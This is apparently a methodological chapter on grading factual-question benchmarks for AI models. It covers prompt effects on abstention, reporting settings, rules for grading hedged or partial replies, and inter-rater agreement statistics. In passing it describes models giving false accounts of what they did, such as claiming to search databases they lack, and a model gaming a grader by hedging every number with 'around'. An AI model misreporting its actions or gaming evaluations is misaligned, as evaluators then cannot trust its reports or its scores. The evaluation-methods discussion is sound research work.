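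Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that other researchers had carefully relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 image classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. The numbers won't transfer directly to factual questions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on pictures. It may help explain why Haas and colleagues found so many conflicting sources, since they had already selected for hard questions over several steps.

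Checking questions after selecting them can limit the errors that selection collects. ImageNet-A was built from photographs that had fooled a classifier, and people then picked out the clear ones. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The check may not be the only reason, because ImageNet-A's method of selection also seems to collect fewer errors than others do. In SimpleQA, too, the second trainer checked the questions after the test of difficulty.

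### What the prompt does to the counts

The instructions can largely determine how many non-answers a test records, even with the same questions and reference answers. For example, Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* documentation reports that since August 27, 2026, the group has added a short text after each question, beginning "This is a guessing game, not a test." The text tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong, that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and that it should give its single best guess.

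Epoch AI chose the prompt's wording after testing nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models. With the question alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the chosen wording cut the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%.

The instruction describes the scoring accurately, because Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers. It also allows a fairer comparison of how much models know, as the instruction never to abstain did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. But the resulting wrong answers are a poor measure of how often a model would mislead someone who simply asked the question. When Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, it could have answered at most 18% wrongly. When it has to guess, it gives a wrong answer to nearly every question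 it can't answer correctly. The prompt therefore encourages models to guess rather than admit ignorance, even though Epoch AI describes admitting ignorance as more desirable than answering incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis gives models the opposite advice on AA-Omniscience. It asks for just the answer, but tells models to say so if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Counts of wrong answers under this prompt aren't comparable with those under Epoch AI's, even for the same model and questions.

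### Settings to fix and report

Besides the questions, evaluators need to hold at least five things constant when they compare models, and publish them with the results.

- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before the user's question, and any text added to the question itself.
- Web access. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search.
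- Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets it to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value.
- Reasoning effort, or how much work the model does before it answers. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 got 77% of questions right at high effort and 79% at maximum. The effect can be much larger on other tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which consists mostly of other kinds of work.
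- The number of repeats, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Repeating questions matters most on small tests. In the long-document recall test in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), asking each question 25 times instead of 10 helped narrow the average margin of error from 4.7 points to 2.6. AA-Omniscience has thousands of questions, and its scores barely varied over ten passes, so Jackson and colleagues judged one pass sufficient.

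But repeats can't make up for having too few questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 40%, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 4,326 questions, it would be about 1.5 points if the questions were independent, but the 119 about Colombian municipalities hardly are.

The report should also state which version of the test was used. When Artificial Analysis corrected two reference answers in its long-document test and updated the grader, it warned that the old and new scores weren't directly comparable. For openly available models, the report should also name the company running the model. On a combination of tests of long-document recall, reasoning and tool use, 24 of 103 hosted versions scored significantly below copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself.

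The limit on reply length can affect accuracy. The *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* code in Inspect Evals, a public library for running evaluations, allows 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) by default. A reasoning model can use up much of that before it answers, even if the answer is only a name or a date. When the library's maintainers tried to reproduce the published result for GPT-5 Nano, they found no limit stated in the paper and raised theirs to 128,000. They got 10.8% accuracy, close to the published 10.2%, and reported that accuracy was lower under the default limit.

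## Assigning a grade to difficult replies

Most replies to a short factual question are easy to grade because they give the reference answer, give a different answer or admit ignorance. Difficult replies mix these or do something else, such as dispute the question. Wei and colleagues included examples of several kinds of difficult reply in SimpleQA's grading prompt. Haas and colleagues revised that prompt for SimpleQA Verified after looking for replies that the same grader graded inconsistently over repeated readings.

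### Three questions in order

A rater can work out most grades by asking three questions in order.

1. Does the reply commit to an answer? "Probably Weghorst" does, despite the hedge. "Weghorst or van Dijk" doesn't.
2. Does that answer contain everything the question asked for?
3. Does anything in the reply contradict the reference answer?

A reply is wrong if anything in it contradicts the reference answer. Otherwise, it is correct if it commits to a complete answer, and a non-answer if it doesn't.

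The check for contradiction comes last, even though a contradiction alone can settle the grade, because a rater has to know what a reply claims before judging whether it conflicts with the ground truth. For example, "I first thought of van Dijk, but it was Weghorst" mentions the wrong player but doesn't claim that he scored. Raters also need to check replies that give no answer. In one example from SimpleQA's prompt, a chatbot says it doesn't know the names of Barack Obama's children but adds that he has three, which is wrong because he has two.

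*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a similar order in FactForm, a form that a language model fills in for each reply. The model records whether the reply commits to one answer, several or none, and then compares a single answer with the reference. If they don't match, it consults facts from Wikipedia or, failing that, its own knowledge. Last, it checks the reply for a false statement about what was asked. A program turns the entries into a score between 0 and 1.

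With a fixed order, raters can also see where they first disagree. When Feng and colleagues had two models fill in the form for 842 answers, the entries differed for 41. The models first disagreed about commitment in five cases, about the match with the reference in nine, about a false statement in seven, and about the outside facts or their own knowledge in the other 20.

### Hedges and lists of guesses

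Expressing doubt doesn't change a reply's grade, even when the reply sounds like a refusal at first. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. But under the three questions, such a reply commits to the name that follows. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt.

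A reply with two candidates, one of them right, can get any of the three grades depending on how it relates them:

- "Van Dijk and Weghorst" claims that both scored, so it is wrong.
- "Either van Dijk or Weghorst" claims only that one of them did. That is true, but the reply doesn't choose, so it is a non-answer.
- "Either van Dijk or Weghorst, most likely Weghorst" makes a choice, and the choice is correct.

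The two SimpleQA prompts disagree on replies that offer several answers without choosing one. Wei and colleagues marked a reply wrong for offering three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of which was right. Haas and colleagues reworded the same example slightly and classed it as a non-answer. Under their revised instructions, a reply may mention several candidates as long as it eventually commits to one, and the grader then judges that one.

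They wanted to make sure that a model never gains by listing guesses. Doing so can't raise accuracy under either prompt. But on a test that deducts points for wrong answers, a list of guesses lost as many points under the older prompt as naming the wrong player, and now it loses no more than "I don't know". The change seems fair, because a reader of the list at least knows that the question is still open.

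Human raters may be more lenient than either prompt. In Feng and colleagues' main test, about 2% of the answers offered several candidates without choosing one. The annotators, who looked up the facts themselves, judged 69% of these answers correct. The sample is small, but the result suggests that raters need the rule in writing.

### Extra details

The first of the four patterns that Haas and colleagues found most confusing is a correct answer with extra information. In one example, the question is who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, and the reference answer is Sri Prakasa. The reply names him but adds that he served until 27 May 1950, which would still put the period in question within his term.

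Either the reply or the question has the wrong year. The original prompt supported two grades here, because the reply doesn't contradict the reference answer, which is only a name, but the prompt allowed hedging only if the response contained "no incorrect information", and a grader could take that as a general ban on errors. Haas and colleagues told the grader that only the direct answer counts. Extra information, including a correction to the question, doesn't affect the grade unless it contradicts the reference answer, so the reply about Sri Prakasa counts as correct.

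The drawback is that replies containing false claims can pass. A reply that names Weghorst but gets the final score wrong is still graded correct. It would be graded wrong under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), which fails any answer that "adds a false claim".

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, also grade answers to questions about images strictly. They judge separately whether each reply covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradictions, and a reply must pass both checks. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's black signature as white.

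Strictness makes sense for the mural, since the user asked for an elaborate description and the color is part of it. It makes less sense for a question with a one-word answer, because the grader would have to check claims that the reference answer doesn't cover. A model that gives long answers would also have more chances to fail than one with the same knowledge that gives short answers. FactForm compromises by penalizing false statements about the thing asked, such as a wrong year for an event, and ignoring other mistakes.

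A rater who follows Haas and colleagues should read "correct" as meaning that the model answered the question, not that everything it said was true.

### Incomplete answers

SimpleQA's written definitions make an incomplete list a non-answer, but its examples don't always follow them. Both versions of the prompt mark "Malia." wrong as a reply to the question about Obama's children, but count it as a non-answer if the reply names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter.

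The likely reason is that a single name, offered as the full answer, implies that there is only one child, while the other reply makes clear that its answer is incomplete. So the rater should check whether a reply presents its list as complete. If it does, omitting an item amounts to contradicting the ground truth.

It is less clear how to grade an answer that is too coarse, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year. Giving only the year doesn't imply that there was no month, so by the definitions it should be a non-answer. In practice, graders have been harsher. In Wei and colleagues' audit, the automatic grader marked seven such incomplete answers incorrect. Jackson and colleagues' grading prompt for AA-Omniscience likewise marks "1.5" wrong when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library.

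When a reference answer contains more than the question asked for, the reply only has to match the part that was asked for. If the question is which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* shows a wedding, the season and episode number are enough, even when the reference also gives the title.

### Approximate numbers

Another confusing pattern is a number that is nearly right. One question is how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. The reply is three per minute, or 180 per hour.

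SimpleQA's original rule required a number to be correct to the reference's last significant figure, so for a reference of 120k, 115k and 124k were correct and 113k was wrong. The rule is ambiguous for a reference of 200, which doesn't show how many of its figures are significant. An answer of 180 is correct if only the 2 is significant, because it rounds to 200, but wrong if all three figures are.

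With the ranges Haas and colleagues introduced, the accepted answers would probably run from 198 to 202, and 180 would be wrong. Two raters would then give the same grade, though someone might prefer a wider range for a historical estimate.

Both prompts can treat a vague number as a non-answer. If the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is wrong, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are non-answers because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. "More than 50k" is compatible with 120k. "Around 100k" is harder to defend as a non-answer, since a wrong name is still marked wrong when it is hedged. Arguably, "around" widens the claim, whereas "I think" only expresses doubt about it. But a model could avoid penalties by putting "around" before every number, so it is worth checking how many of its non-answers do this.

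### Replies that find nothing or deny the premise

In the other two patterns, the model attributes the lack of an answer to the question or the sources. When asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, one model replied that it couldn't find such a player in the major databases it had access to, suggested that he might have played at a lower level, and asked for more details. The reference answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. When asked how many years Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*, another model replied that the show never gives an exact number and only indicates that he had been there a long time. The reference answer is 7.

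SimpleQA's original examples of non-answers included "I don't know" and a request for context, but no claim that the information was missing. Haas and colleagues added two such examples, one saying that it can't find any information about the number of Obama's children and the other saying that the "provided text" doesn't mention them. Under the revised instructions, both replies above become non-answers.

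That is the natural grade for the Guzmán reply. A model without search has no databases to consult, so its account of what it did is probably false, but the reply makes no claim about his name. The reply about Burt is harder to grade. If the reference answer is right, the show does give the number, and a viewer who believed the reply would stop looking for it, which is worse for the viewer than a plain "I don't know". However, the reply gives no other number, and a grader who has only the reference answer of 7 can't check what the series says.

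A reply that flatly denies the question's premise counts as incorrect. Both prompts mark "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect because it makes a claim that contradicts the reference answer. By the same reasoning, a rater can mark "There was no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988" as incorrect and "I couldn't find one" as a non-answer. The difference in wording is slight, and graders often disagree about such replies.

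### Empty and cut-off replies

An empty reply contains neither the reference answer nor a contradiction of it, so it is a non-answer. The prompts in AA-Omniscience and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* explicitly include this rule. When a reply breaks off at the length limit, the rater can grade any answer given before that point. If there is none, the reply is also a non-answer.

A reply cut off by a length limit can be counted as an abstention, but the limit caused it, not caution, and the choice of grade can affect the score. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon capped ordinary replies at 256 tokens and graded cut-off replies as they stood. With the finished version of the open model OLMo 3 7B, 11.2% of replies hit the cap. Its score at a threshold of 75% was −0.23. Counting every cut-off reply as a non-answer would have made it −0.14, and counting every one as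 wrong would have made it −0.48. All three scores are below the 0 that always abstaining would have earned, but the choice might change the result of a closer comparison between two models. For models that reason before answering, Moon coded unfinished reasoning as abstention.

Many non-answers also don't have a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. In Moon's main test at that threshold, 12.7% of replies were non-answers with such a phrase there, and another 7.7% were non-answers without one. A program that searched first sentences for these phrases would have missed nearly four in ten non-answers. Some of the missed non-answers were replies that had been cut off, including about a quarter of those from OLMo 3.

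### Adding a fourth grade

Some benchmarks give certain difficult replies a separate grade. AA-Omniscience grades an answer "partially correct" when it is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

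A partially correct grade separates a rounded figure from a false one, which is useful to someone choosing a model. In AA-Omniscience's main score, a partial answer neither gains nor loses a point. But the grader then has another boundary to draw, and the examples in the prompt show how hard that is. A profit of "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary, but "100.2 million" is fully correct when the reference is 100 million. Similarly, "25" is partially correct for 24.8, but "1.5" is wrong for version 1.5.0.

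The new grade also covers some replies that SimpleQA's original rule would mark wrong, such as "25", or correct, such as "28.1 million".

Raters may have trouble with in-between grades. Feng and colleagues ran four automatic graders twice on the same answers and found that labels such as "partial" and "coarser" were among the least likely to be repeated in the second run. The graders were much more consistent about whether a reply gave an answer and whether that answer was correct.

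The other unstable label was "cannot judge". It resembles "unknown", the fourth grade in the FACTS Leaderboard's closed-book test, which the grader can give when it is unsure whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues report that this option made an already accurate grader more accurate, which is plausible because the grader no longer has to guess.

Unlike the other grades, "unknown" describes only the grader's difficulty, not whether the model answered. It leaves replies without a verdict, and these replies may not be a random sample. In Feng and colleagues' audit, between 79% and 89% of the "cannot judge" answers that people could label were correct. A benchmark that treated such answers as failures or dropped them would understate how often the model was right. The FACTS results table has no column for such replies. It would be better to send them to a person.

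Requests for clarification could also have a separate grade. SimpleQA treats "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" as a non-answer, which seems right for a question that names Barack Obama. But some questions in the set are ambiguous, such as the one about the distance between two cities. "By road or by air?" is arguably the best reply to that question, but it gets the same grade as "I don't know".

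A separate grade would credit models for noticing the ambiguity and help test builders find faulty questions. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on answering from supplied text, goes further. It has different codes for refusing because the text is ambiguous, contradicts itself, lacks the necessary fact or conflicts with the question's premise, among other defects.

Someone would then have to decide whether each question was ambiguous enough to justify asking for clarification, which means judging the question as well as the reply. The grade also wouldn't show whether the model could have answered. Finding that out would take another turn of conversation, which would change the test.

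Clarifying questions aren't always good for users, either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read responses containing a planted violation. Those whose chatbot had asked clarifying questions agreed with the faulty paragraph 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the others, and reported the problem less often (30% against 38%). Perhaps the questions made the chatbot seem more careful than it was. This counts against automatically awarding points for clarification, but it isn't a reason to mark it wrong.

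An answer that contradicts the reference is wrong even if the reply also asks for clarification. One of SimpleQA's examples of a wrong reply suggests the names Betsy and Olivia for Obama's daughters, advises the user to clarify, and asks whether that was right.

### "Doesn't know" and "won't say"

One of SimpleQA's questions asks for the first and last name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A model might reply that it lacks the information, or it might decline to name her on the grounds that she is a private person. Both replies are non-answers, but it is debatable whether they should be counted together.

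The two replies have much the same effect on the user, since neither gives the correct name or a false one. *Know Your Limits* defines abstention broadly enough to cover both, along with refusals over potential harm. If the test is meant to measure how often a chatbot misleads people, the two can be counted together.

Raters also can't see why a model declined, and models use similar wording for safety refusals and for missing knowledge. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) lists 35 phrases as markers of safety refusals and 52 as markers of missing knowledge. "Cannot answer" and "I'm sorry" are on the safety list, while "cannot find" is on the knowledge list. A program that applied these lists literally would find a safety marker in SimpleQA's example of a model that says it can't answer "without researching the web".

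A person reading the whole reply would avoid that mistake, but the reason the reply gives for not answering may be untrue. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which is about making models forget selected information, includes the reply template "That hasn't been included in my training data". This would be false if the model had learned the information and then had it removed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their wording, warns that models' descriptions of what they are doing often differ from what they do.

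The argument for separating refusals where the model cannot answer from those where it should not is that they have different causes and remedies. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes this its main division, and its "cannot" category includes refusals to discuss events after the model's training data ends. Suppose two models each decline 200 questions out of 1,000, one from ignorance and the other over privacy. Web search could help the first model answer most of its 200, but it would not help the second, whose developer would have to change the privacy rule or decide that it was working as intended. A refusal over privacy also doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

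Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Old Habits Die Hard* that policy refusals behave differently from failures of knowledge. They measured how strongly a behavior persists from one turn of a conversation to the next, on a scale where 1 means the previous turn makes no difference. Refusals of harmful requests scored almost 1.6 on average across three open models, and wrong answers to factual questions scored about 1.1.

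The comparison is with wrong answers, though, not with "I don't know". Simhi and colleagues also put similar questions next to each other, so a model that judged every request separately might still refuse several in a row. Either way, evaluators should ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that one refusal can't lead to the next.

The best compromise is probably to keep a single grade for non-answers and record the stated reason beside it. Without the reasons, readers can't break down the total later. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does something similar for questions that can't be answered from an image. It labels refusals based on missing evidence separately from other refusals, and also flags replies that both refuse and attempt an answer.

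The distinction matters more for some questions than others. Policy refusals are probably rare on trivia about goals and album releases, but they could make up most of the non-answers to questions about the lives of named people.

To better understand why a model refused, an evaluator can require it to answer and check whether the answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain on SimpleQA, few of the extra answers it gave were right, so its refusals look much more like ignorance than withheld knowledge.

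### Grades for common cases

These grades follow SimpleQA Verified's instructions where they cover the case. The reasons in brackets are for the rater to record beside a non-answer.

| Reply | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a hedge | correct | It commits to the right answer |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | wrong | It commits to a wrong answer |
| Two candidates, both asserted, one right | wrong | The other contradicts the reference |
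| Two candidates, no choice made | non-answer (undecided) | It commits to neither |
| Several candidates, then a choice | grade the choice | The choice is the answer |
| Right answer with a false extra detail | correct, unless the detail contradicts the reference | Only the direct answer counts |
| Part of a list, presented as complete | wrong | It implies that nothing is missing |
| Part of a list, with the gap admitted | non-answer (incomplete) | It contradicts nothing |
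| Exact number within the accepted range | correct | The range is part of the reference |
| Exact number outside the range | wrong | It contradicts the reference |
| Vague number, such as "more than 50k" | non-answer (vague) | It neither confirms nor contradicts |
| Request for clarification only | non-answer (clarification) | It gives no answer |
| Denial of the premise | wrong | The reference rules the denial out |
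| "I could not find this person" | non-answer (nothing found) | It makes no claim about the answer |
| Refusal on privacy or policy grounds | non-answer (policy) | It gives no answer |
| Empty reply | non-answer (technical) | There is nothing to compare |
| Cut-off reply | grade any answer already given, otherwise non-answer (technical) | The length limit may be the cause |

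## Labelling by hand and measuring agreement between raters

Grading rules are useful only if different people apply them the same way. A test with thousands of replies usually needs several raters, and nobody has time to check every grade, so evaluators have two or more people grade some of the replies independently and measure how often the grades match. Researchers call this inter-rater reliability or inter-annotator agreement. Close agreement means the grades don't depend much on who assigned them, but they can still be wrong if the raters make the same mistake.

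### Grading thousands of replies

A sound procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Write down the rules, with an example reply for each grade and for every kind of difficult reply that is likely to come up.
2. Run a pilot. Two or more raters separately grade 50 to 100 replies, compare their grades and rewrite the rules wherever they differed. These replies then stay out of the agreement figures, because the raters have discussed them.
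3. Remove the models' names and shuffle the replies.
4. Divide the replies among the raters at random, so that everyone grades some from each model. If one person graded all of a model's replies, a strict rater would look like a bad model.
5. Have a second rater grade a share of the replies without seeing the first rater's grades.
6. Calculate agreement from these original grades, both overall and for each grade.
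7. Settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Keep both original grades, the final grade and the reason for it.

The pilot can take several rounds. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with tools such as email and booking systems refrain from acting when they should. Before measuring agreement, two of the researchers reviewed graded responses in three main rounds of 100 task pairs each. During this review, they added a rule that an agent has abstained if it does the safe parts of a task but blocks the problematic part.

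A new rater who has only the written instructions can test whether the rules are clear better than someone who wrote them, because the writer remembers the intended meaning.

Evaluators can choose replies for double grading at random, but the sample may contain almost none of a rare grade. When Kalai and colleagues told o4-mini never to abstain, only 0.4% of its replies were non-answers, so a random sample of 200 would include about one. Evaluators can instead divide the replies into groups, for instance by model or by whether they contain a phrase such as "I don't know", and take extra replies from the groups where they expect the rare grade. They then need to weight each group by its share of all the replies when calculating an overall figure.

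Agreement has to be measured before raters settle their disagreements, because once they have discussed a reply, they nearly always give it the same grade. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks complaints about AI on social media, two annotators judged each item independently, calculated their agreement, and then reached a consensus on the items where they differed.

### Cohen's kappa

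Suppose that two raters, A and B, have each graded the same 200 replies.

| | B: correct | B: non-answer | B: wrong | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 90 | 0 | 3 | 93 |
| A: non-answer | 0 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| A: wrong | 2 | 3 | 50 | 55 |
| B's total | 92 | 43 | 65 | 200 |

They agree on 90 + 40 + 50 = 180 replies, or 90%. But two people who assigned grades at random would also agree sometimes, and more often if they both used one grade for most replies. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

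κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, imagine that each rater hands out the same number of each grade as before, but at random. A calls 46.5% of replies correct and B calls 46.0% correct, so both would say "correct" for 0.465 × 0.460 = 21.4% of them. The same calculation gives 5.6% for non-answers and 8.9% for wrong answers. The total is 35.9%, so

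κ = (0.900 − 0.359) / (1 − 0.359) = 0.84.

A kappa of 0.84 means that the raters achieved 84% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

A single kappa doesn't show where the raters disagreed. In this example, 15 of the 20 disagreements are between non-answer and wrong. A breakdown by grade makes the weak spot easier to see:

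| Grade | At least one rater gave it | Both gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95 | 90 | 95% |
| Non-answer | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| Wrong | 70 | 50 | 71% |

These raters recognize correct answers easily but have trouble telling non-answers from wrong answers, a distinction that a three-grade test adds to the older kind. On 12 replies A chose non-answer and B chose wrong, and on only three was it the other way around. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. More likely, the raters read a rule differently, perhaps the one for replies that deny a question's premise. The remedy is to clarify the rule and regrade every reply of that kind, including the ones that only one person graded.

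### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa is for two people who both grade every reply in the sample. Fleiss' kappa, which dates from 1971, handles three or more if each reply gets the same number of grades. It uses the same formula, but Pₒ is now the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over all the replies. With three raters, all three pairs agree if the grades are unanimous, and only one pair agrees if they split two to one.

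Liu, Zhang and colleagues used kappa to check the grades in their test of AI agents. The test has 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair the agent should carry out one version and refuse the other or ask for clarification, for example because the request no longer specifies which booking the user means. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and marked whether the agent had abstained. They were unanimous on 183 and split on 17, so the average agreement between pairs of raters was (183 + 17/3)/200 = 94.3%. About 32% of the responses were abstentions, so chance agreement was 0.32² + 0.68² = 56.5%. These rounded figures give a kappa of 0.87, and the researchers report 0.865.

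Three people from outside the team then graded 80 new responses and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.913. Their agreement is probably better evidence that the written rules were clear than the researchers' own agreement, since the researchers had developed the rules together. But all six raters only had to decide whether an agent had abstained. Raters who use three grades also have to judge whether an answer is correct, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.84 above.

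Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three statistics. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing grades (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*), so it suits a project where some replies have two grades and others have four, or where raters leave partway through. With two raters and no missing grades, alpha is almost equal to Cohen's kappa, and for the 200 replies above both are 0.84.

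Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others, and so can a weighted version of kappa. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a non-answer and −1 for a wrong answer, one could count a disagreement between non-answer and wrong as half as serious as one between correct and wrong. In the example, that would raise kappa from 0.84 to 0.86. The unweighted figure seems preferable for a three-grade test, because the purpose of the third grade is to separate non-answers from wrong answers.

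Evaluators should also say whether a reliability figure describes one rater or a panel. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded responses on a scale from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, but the reliability of the panel's average, on a related measure, was 0.802. If most replies in a test have only one grade, the single-rater figure is the relevant one.

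### When nearly all replies get the same grade

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most replies, if one grade is far more common than the others. Suppose two raters, A and B, grade 200 replies to a very hard test as either correct or wrong. Both call 180 of the replies wrong. Of the other 20, A calls 10 correct and B calls the other 10 correct. The raters agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa is about -0.05 because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement.

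Raw agreement is 90%, as before. But each rater labelled 95% of the replies as wrong, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05, meaning the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative that uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two grades, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of replies given one of the grades, averaged over the raters. Here the estimate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

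For the same 200 replies, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89 because they estimate chance agreement differently. Under kappa's model, two raters who grade almost every reply as wrong would agree most of the time by chance. AC1's formula assumes that raters seldom guess when their grades are lopsided. The two measures differ much less when the grades are more evenly spread. In the three-grade example, kappa is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.85.

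Many researchers regard the low kappa as a defect. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, calls it a textbook case of the "kappa paradox" and cites a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. When chance agreement is close to observed agreement, a small change in either can change kappa greatly. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a milder case, in which annotators answered yes to a yes-or-no judgment only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

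Kappa can be exactly 0 when agreement is very high. If one rater gives every reply the same grade, observed agreement equals chance agreement, however often the other rater gives that grade. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports a kappa of 0.000 for some sets of items for this reason, and relies on AC1 and raw agreement instead.

But a low kappa can also point to a real problem. In the two-grade example, both raters would report that the model got 5% of the questions right, but they would name entirely different questions. The AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show this disagreement. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, take a low kappa seriously for this reason. They had language models judge whether medical answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers with a kappa of 0.000, because nearly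 every judgment was "no" and the models didn't agree on which answers deserved a "yes".

Another part of the work on AI agents is a good test of the two views. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had three members of their own team judge whether 100 pairs of tasks were well designed, and later had the three outsiders judge 40 other pairs.

| Raters | Pairs of tasks | Judged well designed, on average | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa |
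|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 96% | 0.921 | 0.045 |
| Outsiders | 40 | 93% | 0.981 | 0.866 |

They dismiss the kappa of 0.045 as a result of the lopsided judgments and prefer AC1. But the outsiders' judgments were almost as lopsided, and their kappa was high. The individual judgments explain the difference. The three researchers flagged four, six and two pairs as flawed, but no pair was flagged by all three. The three outsiders flagged three, two and three, and they all flagged the same two pairs. AC1 differed little between the groups, while kappa differed widely, although the outsiders' kappa depends on only three pairs that any of them flagged.

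AC1 is more useful for judging the overall quality of the tasks, since everyone agreed that nearly all were fine. The researchers' low kappa was informative for deciding which tasks to throw out. The simplest solution for an evaluator is to publish the full table of grades with both statistics, so readers can see how often the raters agreed on the rare grade.

### How many replies to grade twice

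Agreement figures come from samples, so they need confidence intervals, as James recommends. When n replies have been graded twice, a rough 95% margin of error for kappa is

1.96 × √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/n) / (1 − Pₑ).

For the 200 replies in the three-grade example, the margin is about 0.06, which puts kappa between 0.78 and 0.91. The next table gives the margin for other sample sizes, assuming the same pattern of agreement.

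| Replies graded twice | Margin of error for kappa |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±0.15 |
| 100 | ±0.09 |
| 200 | ±0.06 |
| 400 | ±0.05 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 |

The margin of error in measured agreement depends on the number of replies graded twice, not the percentage. Grading 200 replies twice gives about the same margin whether the test has 2,000 replies or 20,000. A rule such as "double-grade 10%" therefore yields too few double-graded replies on a small test and possibly more than necessary on a large one.

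With very few items, it may be better not to calculate kappa. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* had only 36 ratings to compare (six criteria for each of six provinces and territories), and most were likely to fall into the same category. Its researchers decided that kappa would mislead more than inform, and disclosed that they had left it out.

About 200 replies give a reasonable overall agreement figure but less precise figures for individual grades. In the example, both raters chose non-answer for 40 of the 55 replies to which at least one of them gave that grade, or 73%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many replies. It would take even more if non-answers were rarer than in the example, unless the evaluator deliberately sampled more of them.

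The formula also assumes that the replies are independent, but replies to the same question often aren't. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, studied many replies to few questions. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

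Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A rater who doesn't know that a rule is different in Scotland will probably miss the error in every chatbot's reply to the question, on every day it is asked.

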